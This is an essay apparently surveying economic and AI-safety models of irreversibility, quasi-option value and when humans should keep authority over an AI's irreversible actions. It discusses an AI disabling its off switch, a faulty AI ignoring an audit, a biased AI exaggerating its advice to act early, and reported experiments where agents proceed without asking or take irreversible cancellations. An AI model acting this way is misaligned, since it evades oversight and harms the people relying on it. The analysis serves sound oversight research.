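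Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on investment treats the chance to invest later as a kind of financial option and uses another measure. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) defines this measure as the best result when the principal can act now or later and will learn in between, minus the best result when the choice is now or never. In the running example, that is 8.5 − 4.5 = 4. The principal should wait whenever this measure is positive, because it already subtracts what acting at once would have earned.

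Quasi-option value alone does not show whether the principal should wait. Traeger's rule adds the value of being able to act later without having learned anything, and the principal should act at once only if doing so is worth more than the sum. If the chance of failure is 4%, acting at once is worth 5.6, the quasi-option value is 4, and the value of being able to act later without having learned anything is 4.6. Waiting is therefore worth 8.6, so the principal should wait. Comparing 5.6 with the quasi-option value alone would wrongly lead the principal to act at once.

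Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the two measures are related. According to Traeger, Fisher later tried to show that they were equivalent, and Mensink and Requate corrected him in 2005.

Risk aversion is a separate reason for caution. A risk-averse principal may refuse the action in the running example even if nobody will learn more about it. Quasi-option value does not require risk aversion, since it is 5 in the example even for a risk-neutral principal, but it is zero for any principal if no information is coming.

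### From waiting to human authority

An argument from quasi-option value to human authority needs five premises:

1. The action is irreversible.
2. Useful information will arrive in time.
3. Waiting costs less than the information is worth.
4. The human will use the information.
5. The AI would not wait of its own accord.

The first premise matters because a principal who can undo an action can also learn by taking it. Suppose a company could restore a deleted database from backups for 20 instead of losing 100. The quasi-option value would then be 0.05 × 20 = 1, no more than the cost of waiting.

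The second and third premises depend on how good the information is. A review is one kind of delay that produces information. A reviewer who blocked 5% of good actions had to catch about 30% of harmful ones to justify a loss of 1 from the delay.

Together, the first three premises support delay by whoever decides:

| Who decides | What the decider does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Acts at once | 4.5 |
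| AI | Waits and uses the information | 8.5 |
| Human | Waits and uses the information | 8.5 |
| Human | Waits and approves the action regardless | 3.5 |

Human authority is worth 4 if the AI would act at once and the human would use the information. It is worth 0 if the AI would also wait, and −1 if the human would approve the action regardless.

Real deciders are less consistent than this. Suppose the human uses the information in a share u of cases and approves regardless in the rest, while the AI waits and uses the information in a share w of cases and acts at once in the rest. The human's expected result is 3.5 + 5u and the AI's is 4.5 + 4w, so the human should decide only if

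u > 0.2 + 0.8w.

If the AI never waits, the human has to use the information only 20% of the time to do better. That threshold rises to 60% if the AI waits in half of all cases, and to 92% if it waits in 90% of them.

*Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect* offers some support for the fourth premise. Its subjects chose more flexible investments when they expected more information, as Henry's theory predicts. But people who plan their own investments sensibly may still approve an AI's proposals without much thought.

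Even if the fifth premise is true, the operator can require the AI to wait, for example by delaying every deletion for a week, instead of giving a human authority over the decision. This also yields 8.5 if the AI then uses what it learns during the week. The case for having a human decide is therefore strongest when a compulsory delay would not be enough.

### Learning about the AI

A compulsory delay would not be enough if the missing information concerned the AI itself. Suppose the 5% chance of loss comes from a possible fault in the AI, and an audit next week will show whether the fault exists. A faulty AI might ignore or misread the audit, so its decision would be least reliable in the one case where the audit matters. Waiting would be worth 8.5 if a human could read the audit and stop the action, but 3.5 if the faulty AI went ahead regardless.

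The human could instead delegate now and take back control if the audit goes badly. That works for reversible actions. If the action is irreversible, the human would regain control too late, so the human has to hold the decision beforehand. This reasoning gives no special reason for the human to keep reversible decisions from the AI.

It also assumes that the information arrives whether or not the AI acts, which Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call independent learning. Under dependent learning, only acting produces the information. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether an offshore field contains enough oil. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some early action, although how much depends on how many wells the company has to drill. Fisher and Hanemann think independent learning is more common in decisions about nature, because biologists can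 study a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down.

With AI, dependent learning may be more common, since operators learn a lot about a system by letting it work. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, a firm that waits keeps its flexibility but builds no capability, while a firm that runs a pilot learns something and can still put off full deployment. An operator could likewise let an AI handle reversible actions while a human decides the irreversible ones, and extend the AI's authority as it proves reliable, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes. The trial will be misleading if the AI fails only in the kind of situation the operator kept from it.

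### Learning what people want

Waiting can also give people time to learn what they want. A family might ask an AI to clear out the files of a relative who has died, and realize a month later that they want to keep the letters. Even an adviser who is well informed about the present cannot report a preference that nobody has formed yet. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) derives an option value from uncertainty about future preferences, and finds that it can be a powerful reason for conservation.

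This is a reason to wait and ask the family, but an AI that shares their aims could decide to do that on its own. The off-switch game models this idea with a machine that is unsure what a human wants. Human authority matters more if the AI's aims differ from the family's, because the AI could then hear what they want and delete the letters anyway.

The human and the AI may each have information the other lacks. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the human knows her preferences and the AI knows how good its proposals are likely to be. The AI chooses whether to defer to the human, and the human chooses whether to override it. If the human keeps every decision, she protects her preferences but still depends on the AI to find out whether a proposal will work.

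### Whether AI systems wait

An AI may undervalue flexibility because it never considers waiting. If it compares acting only with doing nothing, it takes the action in the running example because 4.5 is more than zero. The AI can make this mistake even if it shares the human's values.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether current agents pause to ask before acting. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced agents' task descriptions with a meaningless placeholder and recorded whether they asked what the task was. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, carried on with ordinary actions in 81%, 37% and 95% of its responses in three simulated environments. In some of the study's responses, the agent noted that the task was missing and proceeded anyway. Carrying on did no lasting harm in these simulations, and an agent might be more careful when its actions could cause such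 harm.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 31 agents on whether they checked for problems before acting. The three newest models always acted when there was no obstacle and never when there was one. Other agents were less careful. After the smaller model Qwen3.5-27B made an irreversible cancellation, it often mentioned in its final message that a second item also matched the request.

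Humans can find it hard to notice when an AI agent fails to wait. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts a chatbot's wrong answer, which the user can read and discard, with an agent's wrong action, which may have lasting effects before anyone sees it. The agent's decision to proceed may never appear as a separate step that someone could question.

Developers can also train systems to wait. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) adds a controller that chooses at each step whether the agent should act, gather more evidence, ask the user or hand the matter to a human. The controller learns by comparing the consequences of different choices at the same point. The fifth premise may therefore be true of one AI system and false of another, so an operator has to test it for each system.

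An agent can also value waiting too highly. Arya, Glover and Routledge (2002), in *Project Assignment Rights and Incentives for Eliciting Ideas*, model a firm in which each employee can take on only one project. An employee with a modest idea may hide it to stay free for a better one later, although the firm would rather use the idea now and keep a colleague free. The firm can sometimes do better by letting one employee assign the projects, so a disagreement about timing can favour delegation.

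### Do irreversible tasks resist automation?

Li (2026) argues in *Metis AI* that AI cannot reliably take over some tasks that people do entirely on computers, such as planning treatment for a cancer patient whose family disagrees about the goals of care. These tasks have some of five characteristics: irreversible consequences, dependence on human relationships, rules whose meaning people dispute, opponents who adapt, and the need for a named person to take responsibility. Li thinks better models will not remove these characteristics, because they belong to the tasks themselves.

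Li argues that standard expected-value optimization gives too little weight to quasi-option value because it treats a decision as a one-off calculation, so an AI built this way would commit too early. That is true of an AI that considers only whether to act now or never. But an AI that includes its own later decision in the calculation will wait, because the expected value is 8.5 from waiting and 4.5 from acting at once. This is still expected-value optimization, and Arrow and Fisher's theory itself maximizes expected benefits over two periods. Henry's planners made the same now-or-never mistake without any AI, so the mistake is not a reason to prefer human deciders in general.

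Li's own classification also does not treat irreversibility as enough to make a task resist automation. Li says that the most resistant tasks have at least three of the five characteristics. Li's example of pure irreversibility is a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade, yet high-frequency market-making, in which algorithms buy and sell continuously, appears among the tasks that AI handles reliably. Quasi-option value could explain this, because waiting is not worthwhile when each trade risks little and even a short delay ruins it. But losses on small trades can add up. Li notes that the trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 when a dormant algorithm became active again. A limit on total losses would address that risk better than human approval of each trade.

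Li also argues that reviewers tend to accept AI recommendations uncritically, so for the resistant tasks a human should do the work with AI support instead of approving a finished recommendation. If Li is right about reviewers, the fourth premise fails for many approval systems, and their reviewers act like the human in the table who waits and approves regardless. The paper relies on theory and examples, and does not test experimentally whether humans who lead the work make better irreversible decisions.

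The need for a named person to take responsibility is a more direct argument for having a human decide, and it doesn't depend on quasi-option value. A court may require a judge to answer for a sentence even if an AI would have waited just as long and reached the same decision.

### When waiting is irreversible too

In one of Li's cases, users have shared a post about a disputed election two million times in four hours, and a classifier flags it as incitement with 73% confidence. Removing the post silences a political voice when it matters, while leaving it up may contribute to violence. Neither choice preserves the moderator's options, so irreversibility alone doesn't favour waiting.

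The OECD makes a similar point about cost-benefit analysis, that both the costs of a policy and the loss of benefits from not adopting it can be irreversible. If a city builds a flood barrier and the floods never come, it can't get the money back, but if it waits, a flood could destroy things it can't recover.

In the running example, suppose the opportunity might disappear during the week of waiting. If missing it means only forgoing the gain of 10, waiting is better if the chance of missing it is below about 42%. But if the action is closing a gas valve, missing the opportunity might lose 100 in the cases where closing the valve would have worked. Waiting is then better only if that chance is below about 4%. An approval rule that treats doing nothing as the safe choice would get many such cases wrong.

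### Where the irreversibility effect fails

Arrow, Fisher and Henry established the irreversibility effect for all-or-nothing choices like the running example. The effect is less dependable when the principal chooses how much to commit. In 1980, the economist Larry Epstein derived a condition for whether better future information raises or lowers the first commitment, based on how the benefit of committing a little more changes with the principal's later beliefs. If that benefit is a convex function of those beliefs, the prospect of better information is a reason to commit more now.

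In one of Epstein's examples, a firm builds a factory before it knows the price of its product, and hires workers afterwards. Suppose output is K^(1/4) × L^(1/2), where K is the factory's size and L is the number of workers, and the price will be 1 or 3 with equal probability. Once the firm has chosen the best number of workers, its profit before building costs is proportional to the square of the price it expects when hiring. If it learns nothing before hiring, it expects a price of 2, whose square is 4. If it learns the price first, the average of the squares is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The prospect of learning makes the factory more valuable, so the firm builds one about 56% larger, even though it can't reverse the investment.

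Climate models can produce a similar result. *Option Value and Flexibility* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) discusses a model by Gollier, Jullien and Treich in which society chooses its emissions now and again after learning more about the damage. If relative risk aversion is constant and above 1, the prospect of better information is a reason to emit more now. Weitzman assumed a value of 2 in his examples of catastrophic climate change. Salanié and Treich explain that someone who expects to be better informed will make fewer mistakes later, and so worries less about a choice that makes those mistakes worse. Risk aversion can therefore determine which way the prospect of information changes the first decision, although it is not the source of quasi-option value.

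Salanié and Treich also show how much depends on the assumption that the principal can never go back. If the principal can go back, but at a cost that rises gradually, better information can either raise or lower the first commitment. The direction may depend on fine details of the cost function, such as its third derivative, that nobody is likely to know.

Economists disagree about how much these exceptions matter. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the effect holds widely and that the two cases where they accept that it fails are probably unimportant in practice. The dispute is partly about definitions. Narain and colleagues say the effect holds if better information moves the first choice closer to the one that leaves the most room for later decisions, and by that definition they find that it holds in Epstein's factory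 example. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. Salanié and Treich later conclude that the direction of the effect is usually ambiguous.

The decision whether an AI may delete an archive is all or nothing, so these exceptions do not affect it. They could matter when an operator decides how much of an archive to delete now, or how much money to commit to a project. The operator then needs a model of the particular decision to know whether the prospect of learning more is a reason to delete or commit less now.

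## An AI that prefers to act too early or too late

A human who waits to learn more may be relying partly on an AI that has its own preference about when to act. Its advice is much more useful when the AI prefers to act late rather than early, because the human can't go back and act sooner after getting advice too late, but can wait after getting it early.

Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016), in *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, study this asymmetry in firms. In one example, executives rely on a product manager to tell them when to launch a product, and a manager who wants to run a larger operation may push for an early launch. In another, a chief executive relies on a local manager to say when to close a struggling plant, and a manager who would have to relocate may prefer a late closure. An earlier draft (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2015) concludes that it may be best to delegate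 a decision like the launch, but never one like the closure.

### Why late advice is credible and early advice is not

Suppose a company has moved to new software and has to erase its old system for good. The right date is when the last department stops needing the old records, which is equally likely to be any time between month 12 and month 24. The AI knows this date from the start, but the human does not. The loss is the square of the number of months between the erasure and the right date. The AI would like to act 1.5 months too late or too early, and both sides know which. (The numbers come from an example in Grenadier and colleagues' appendix, with years converted to months.)

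At every moment, the AI can say "wait" or "erase", and the human then decides whether to act. Two messages are enough because the AI can convey the date by choosing when to say "erase".

Suppose the AI prefers to act late and the right date to erase the system is month 16. The AI says "wait" until month 17.5 and then "erase". The human works out that month 16 would have been better, but that date has passed and further delay would add to the loss, so the human erases the system at once. The AI gets exactly the date it prefers, so it has no reason to mislead.

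The human must also be willing to wait for this advice. As the AI keeps saying "wait", fewer dates remain possible and the advice becomes less valuable. By month 22.5, the human knows the right date is between months 21 and 24. Month 22.5 is the midpoint of that range, so the human acts then. The expected loss is about 1.9, compared with 12 for a human who gets no advice.

An AI that prefers to act early would like to say "erase" at month 14.5. The human would again infer the right date is month 16, but could now wait for it. Expecting this, the AI would speak even sooner, and its advice would become less precise, as in the reservoir example. At best, it can reveal whether the right date is before or after month 21, and the human then acts at month 16.5 or 22.5. The expected loss is 5.25, nearly three times the loss with the late-leaning AI.

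If the AI could send only one message, at the start, the expected loss would be 5.25 in both cases. (The published example swaps the two AIs' messages, but this does not affect the losses.) The late-leaning AI gives better advice because it withholds the date until the human can no longer use it to act sooner.

### Drilling an oil well

In Grenadier and colleagues' main model, an oil company can drill a well at any time, and the right moment also depends on the oil price X, which is public and moves at random. The regional manager knows θ, the amount of oil in the well, while headquarters knows only that θ is equally likely to be any value between some minimum and 1. Drilling costs I, so headquarters gains θX − I. The manager gains θX − I + b, where a positive bias b gives the manager a reason to drill early and a negative one a reason to drill late.

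Waiting has value while the price is uncertain, so headquarters should wait past the point where the oil covers the cost. It should drill when θX reaches m × I, where m is greater than 1 and rises with the volatility of the price. The manager would drill when θX reaches m × (I − b). If m is 2 and I is 1, headquarters would like to drill when θX reaches 2, a manager with a bias of 0.1 at 1.8, and one with a bias of −0.1 at 2.2.

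A late-leaning manager again reveals θ by recommending drilling at the price they prefer, but an early-leaning manager can only indicate a range for θ. With a bias of 0.1, the early-leaning manager's first recommendation to drill covers every well with θ between 0.52 and 1, and the next covers those between 0.27 and 0.52. Even with a bias of 0.01, the first range runs from 0.82 to 1.

Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko show in *Online Appendix for Timing Decisions in Organizations* that advice from a manager who prefers to act early becomes less informative as the price becomes more volatile. Volatility makes headquarters want to wait longer, which widens its disagreement with the manager. The manager's advice is therefore least informative when waiting is most valuable. A manager who gets no private benefit from acting early but is more impatient than headquarters behaves the same way.

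### Who should decide

When the agent prefers to act late, advice gives the principal as good a result as any timing rule the principal could have committed to in advance. Delegation can't do better, however large the bias, and it can do worse because the principal gives up the right to stop waiting. In the erasure example, the expected loss is 2.25 with delegation and 1.9 with advice.

When the agent prefers to act early, delegation is better than advice if the bias is small and worse if it is large. This matches Dessein's result for decisions about amounts. In the erasure example, the expected loss is again 2.25 under delegation, compared with 5.25 under advice.

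The human can do better still by choosing when to delegate, which the online appendix calls time-contingent delegation. With the early-leaning AI, the human keeps control until month 13.5 and then hands it over for good. If the AI's preferred date has already passed, it acts at once; otherwise it waits until then. This lowers the expected loss to 1.9. With a late-leaning AI, the human would delegate at the start and take control back at month 22.5, which has the same result as listening to the AI's advice.

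For the oil well, headquarters hands over control when the price reaches m × (I + b), so a larger bias b delays the handover. As with any delegation, the handover has to be final, or the agent would go back to hiding what it knows.

In Grenadier and colleagues' formulas, headquarters with no advice gets 75% of what it would gain if it were fully informed, when m is 2 and θ can be anything from 0 to 1.

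| Bias as a share of the drilling cost | Late-leaning agent advises or decides | Early-leaning agent advises | Early-leaning agent decides | Early-leaning agent decides after a timed handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 97.2% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 97.2% |
| 30% | 94.7% | 90.9% | 81.6% | 94.7% |
| 50% | 88.9% | 85.7% | 0% | 88.9% |

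Full delegation to an agent that prefers to act early is no longer better than taking its advice once the agent's bias reaches 20%. At 50%, the agent drills as soon as the oil's value covers the cost of drilling, so headquarters gains nothing.

The 2015 draft shows that a principal should prefer an agent biased toward acting late to one with an equal bias toward acting early, even if the principal can delegate from the start. The table shows that this advantage disappears if the principal can choose when to delegate.

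An unbiased AI adviser can also restrain a hasty decision-maker. If a manager wants to launch a product too early, the AI prefers a later launch than the manager does. It can say "wait" until the right moment, and the manager will follow its advice if their haste is not extreme.

### When acting too early is catastrophic

The model has no catastrophic cost of acting too early. In the erasure example, such a cost might arise if a department still needed records that nobody could recover. Suppose that any erasure before the right date adds a fixed loss K to the usual squared error, and that the AI ignores K when choosing its preferred date. The expected losses are then:

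| Arrangement | K = 0 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-leaning AI advises | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Late-leaning AI decides | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Early-leaning AI advises | 5.25 | 11.9 | 44.6 | 48 |
| Early-leaning AI decides | 2.25 | 12.25 | 102.25 | 1,002.25 |
| Early-leaning AI decides after a timed handover | 1.9 | 9.7 | 44.6 | 48 |

K barely matters for the late-leaning AI, because it never erases the system too early. The early-leaning AI always erases it too early, so once K exceeds about 9 (the ordinary loss from being three months off), giving that AI full control from the start is worse than taking its advice, even if its bias is small and known.

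A human who keeps control gets little help from the early-leaning AI. The human fears losing the records and so waits longer after any recommendation, which gives the AI more reason to exaggerate. Once K exceeds 72, the AI cannot give informative advice. At a K of 1,000, the human waits until month 24, when erasing is certainly safe. This avoids the catastrophe but is six months late on average. Human control is most valuable here, but its drawbacks are also greatest, because the human has to decide without knowing what the AI knows.

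A timed handover helps only while K is moderate. The best time to hand over control moves from month 13.5 to month 15.5 when K is 10, and to about month 22 when K is 100. When K is above 108, the human should never hand over.

These results depend on the AI ignoring K. If it counted K in full, it would wait for the right date whenever K exceeded 2.25, because the harm from acting early would outweigh its preference for doing so. The danger comes from an AI that prefers to act early and gives too little weight to what could go wrong. Developers who reward agents for completing tasks may produce such systems, though each system has to be tested to see whether it tends to act too early or too late.

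If acting too late is catastrophic, as with closing a gas valve, an AI that prefers to act late is dangerous because its advice always arrives after the right moment. An AI with a small bias toward acting early would be better to put in charge, since it would close the valve slightly too soon every time.

### Getting more from an eager AI

A compulsory delay may not correct an AI's tendency to act too early. If the company waits 1.5 months after every recommendation to erase, an AI that anticipates the delay will recommend erasure 1.5 months sooner, and the erasure will happen on the same date as before. If the AI does not adjust, the erasure would happen on the right date. An operator could test for this by changing the length of the delay in a simulation and checking whether the timing of the AI's recommendations changes.

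Independent monitoring helps with a late-leaning agent even before the principal discovers anything. Grenadier and colleagues consider a principal who might discover the agent's information without being told. Because of this possibility, the agent has less to gain from holding out for its preferred date, so it recommends action sooner.

An eager AI can be much more informative if it has to provide evidence that the human can check. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) studies an agent that chooses which tests to run and can't hide the results. Neither the agent nor the principal knows the answer at first. One example is a drug company that wants its regulator to delay a recall.

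In the model, an agent that wants early action runs the tests and discloses everything immediately. When the principal is close to acting, the agent is tempted to speed up the decision by releasing some information. The principal expects this and waits, so the agent has reason to release the information even sooner. An agent that strongly prefers delay releases just enough information at a time to stop the principal from acting, and the principal gains nothing from it. An agent that only mildly prefers delay discloses everything later, and the principal does gain.

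Before the erasure, the company could require the AI to block access to the old system for a week and show which programs fail. The human would learn more from this test than from an eager AI's recommendation, as long as the AI can't fake or hide the results.

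## Machines that ask before risking an irreversible mistake

An operator who can't review every action could let the AI act alone by default and decide when to ask a human. This takes much less of the human's time than a veto over every proposal. The arrangement prevents irreversible mistakes only if the AI asks before making them.

### What asking is worth

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues study a robot that can act at once, propose an action and wait for a human's answer, or switch itself off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. The robot in this game is instead designed to do what the human wants, but only the human knows how good the action would be.

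Call the action's value to the human U. Acting at once is worth E[U] on average, and switching off is worth 0. A rational human approves the action only if U is positive, so asking is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The value of deferring to the human is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

In the running example, the action gains 10 or, with a 5% chance, loses 100, so this value is 9.5 − 4.5 = 5. The value is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

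The quasi-option value in the same example was also 5. Both numbers measure the expected loss, 0.05 × 100, that someone avoids by learning in time that the action would fail. A principal who waits learns this from events, while the robot learns it from the human's answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. In their model, asking the human doesn't reduce the payoff. If the answer took a week and the delay reduced the payoff by 1, deferring would be worth 4, the same as the net benefit of waiting.

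### Human error and AI overconfidence

Deferring is worth less if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who approves with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how noisy the human's choices are. In the running example, this gives:

| Noise (β) | Good actions blocked | Harmful actions approved | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 5.0 |
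| 5 | 12% | almost none | 3.9 |
| 10 | 27% | almost none | 2.4 |
| 20 | 38% | 0.7% | 1.4 |
| 50 | 45% | 12% | 0.1 |

Once β exceeds about 54, the robot would do better to act without asking. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car should not offer an off switch to an unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool.

The human in this table errs mainly by blocking good actions, because the formula makes mistakes rarer as the stakes rise. A reviewer who trusts the AI too much instead approves harmful ones. Deferring would be worth 1.5 if the human blocked no good actions but approved 70% of harmful ones, and nothing if the human approved everything.

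Overconfidence makes the AI underestimate the value of asking. Suppose the human blocks every harmful action but also 5% of good ones. The AI then expects to gain from asking only if it puts the chance of failure above about 0.5%. If it puts the chance at 0.1% when it is really 5%, it acts alone and scores 4.5 on average, although asking would have scored about 9.0. If the human made no mistakes and asking carried no penalty, the same AI would still ask, because only complete certainty would remove the reason to ask.

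Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot made to doubt itself more than the evidence warrants is more willing to defer but produces less value, and that the loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### When the human knows nothing the AI doesn't

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each side see only part of the situation, but still assume that both want the same outcome. They prove that the AI never needs to ask if the human's information adds nothing to the AI's, and that it can always ask if its own information adds nothing to the human's.

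One example concerns deleting files. The human knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI knows whether the deletion code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Modern code crashes version 1.0, for a loss of 5. Old code fails harmlessly on version 2.0, for a loss of 1. Old code on version 1.0 gains 3, and modern code on version 2.0 gains 5.

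If the AI always asks, the human approves on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0, and the pair earns 1 on average. Under the best policy, which earns 1.75, the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, which could crash the computer. If the AI could also tell the human which kind of code it had, the human could decide every case correctly and the pair could earn 2.

An AI that shares the human's aims and knows far more about the world may have little reason to ask about facts, but it still has reason to ask what the human wants, or about anything else only the human knows. Garber and colleagues find that giving the human more information can make the AI ask less often under the best policy, so how often an AI asks is a poor measure of how well the arrangement works.

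### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

The off-switch game covers one decision. An AI that makes many decisions could learn from its mistakes, unless one of them is permanent. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) calls a situation a trap if entering it causes a loss that the agent can never make up. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 every time and the other ends all rewards forever. An agent that doesn't know which button is which can't safely find out by pressing one. Kosoy notes that many standard learning algorithms explore at random and so eventually enter every trap they encounter.

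Kosoy's solution is a human mentor who can take an action on the agent's behalf. (Kosoy calls this delegation, though here the AI delegates to a human rather than the reverse.) The mentor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about its environment and the mentor. It acts alone only if, under every hypothesis still on the list, the mentor might take the same action.

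With this rule, the agent's average loss compared with the best possible policy approaches zero as its planning horizon grows. The bound on the number of requests for help grows with roughly the fourth root of the horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times as long raises the bound about tenfold. The agent can even outperform the mentor. But the proof covers only finite numbers of situations and hypotheses.

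*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the limit on the number of situations. The agent considers enough of the most plausible models of the world to cover, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the policy that does best under the worst of them. It asks the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this cautious policy. Over time the agent performs at least about as well as the mentor, and its chance of asking falls to zero.

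A sufficiently pessimistic agent of this kind will, with high probability, never cause an event that has not happened before. The designers don't have to describe the disasters they fear, which is useful when nobody can list them all. However, this caution also discourages beneficial actions that nobody has tried. The calculations are intractable in general, so the result describes an ideal agent rather than a usable program.

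### Why ordinary trial and error fails

Most learning theory aims to make the average loss per decision approach zero, which is too weak a goal when a single mistake can be catastrophic. Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in its first million, and each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Its error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, but its chance of having avoided catastrophe has fallen from 37% to about 1 in 23,000.

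*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent whose payoff from each decision is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is its total chance of avoiding catastrophe. It never sees the payoffs, because in practice people observe whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only by asking a mentor, who shows it what the mentor would do. The aim is for the agent's total chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's while requests for help become rare.

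They first prove that this is impossible in general. In the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough period, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof relies on many small risks adding up. For example, an agent might face a million decisions spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of situation. In each kind, one of two actions is safe and the other has an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, and knowing the safe action for one kind doesn't help with the others. An agent that asks 1,000 times learns the safe action for at most a tenth of the kinds. It has to guess in the rest and picks the risky action about half the time, or in roughly 450,000 decisions. Its chance of getting through them all without a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

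### When help can become rare

The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues use the VC dimension to measure how flexible a set of possible rules is. It is the largest number of situations for which the set contains a rule for each possible combination of answers. If the mentor approves every release below some limit and refuses every release above it, the dimension is 1, because no such rule refuses a small release and approves a larger one. In the impossible case, the dimension grows without limit, because each new kind of situation has its own answer.

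A finite VC dimension is enough if no narrow group of new situations is too likely. If an adversary can choose each situation after seeing what the agent has done, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that even the simple rule with one limit does not meet.

For two possible actions, the algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. The agent keeps a list of rules that the mentor might be following and gives each a weight.
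2. In each new situation, it picks a rule at random, with higher-weighted rules more likely, and notes the action that rule recommends.
3. It looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. If it finds none that is close enough, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor does.
4. Otherwise, it takes the recommended action.
5. It also asks at random from time to time and lowers the weights of rules that disagree with the mentor.

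The weights limit how often the agent differs from the mentor, and the similarity check limits the harm when it does. Over a longer period the agent uses a stricter similarity check. Its total extra risk compared with the mentor then approaches zero, and so does the share of decisions on which it asks.

The similarity check depends on an assumption called local generalization. When the mentor has chosen an action in one situation, taking that action in a second situation may be riskier than what the mentor would do there. The assumption is that this extra risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer.

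### Mistakes that change what comes next

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent whose actions affect the situations it faces later. The agent must now earn rewards as well as avoid disaster, and nobody resets it after a mistake. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two unknown actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever.

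Some earlier work judged an agent only by how well it did in whatever situation it had reached. An agent stuck with low rewards forever could pass that test because it had no better options left. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same point and may have reached a better situation.

Local generalization now also covers consequences, so the mentor's action from a similar situation must lead to nearly the same range of next situations. Under this assumption and the earlier learning conditions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and its rate of asking approaches zero, even if there are infinitely many possible situations.

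But the rate of asking may fall very slowly. If one number is enough to describe a situation, the formula gives about 32,000 requests in a million decisions, leaving out constant factors. With ten numbers it gives about 534,000, and with a hundred about 934,000. The count rises because the agent's questions have to cover the whole range of situations, which grows quickly with each number added to the description. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with a set of existing examples, which could greatly reduce the number of requests.

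### Whether the mentor knows the safe action

All of these guarantees are relative to the mentor. An agent that learns to match its mentor perfectly also takes on the mentor's risk of causing ruin, which builds up over many decisions. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to use AI for the task if no such person exists.

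The mentor in these models also has an easier job than someone reviewing an AI's proposals. A surgeon may know a safe way to operate without being able to tell whether an unfamiliar technique is dangerous. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have carried it out. An AI that asks "What would you do?" therefore relies less on the human's judgement than one that asks "May I do this?", but it gives up any better plan it has found.

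### Whether the AI notices that it should ask

Plaut and colleagues assume in their proofs that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two situations are. They acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still a major open problem. A coding agent might face two delete commands that differ by one word, where one clears a test server and the other wipes a customer database. An agent that compared only the text would treat them as nearly identical.

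Even if an AI rarely fails to recognize unfamiliar situations, the risk from those failures adds up. Suppose 100 of its 10,000 decisions involve unfamiliar situations, and acting alone in any one of them carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the AI recognizes 90 of the 100 and a safe mentor handles those, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 35%. If it recognizes 99, the chance is 90%.

An AI may also notice the problem too late. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested an agent in a video game where the coin was in a different place than in training. The agent asked for help when it was unsure which move to make. Asking improved its results, but it rarely asked when it came across the coin. It began asking repeatedly only after it had gone wrong.

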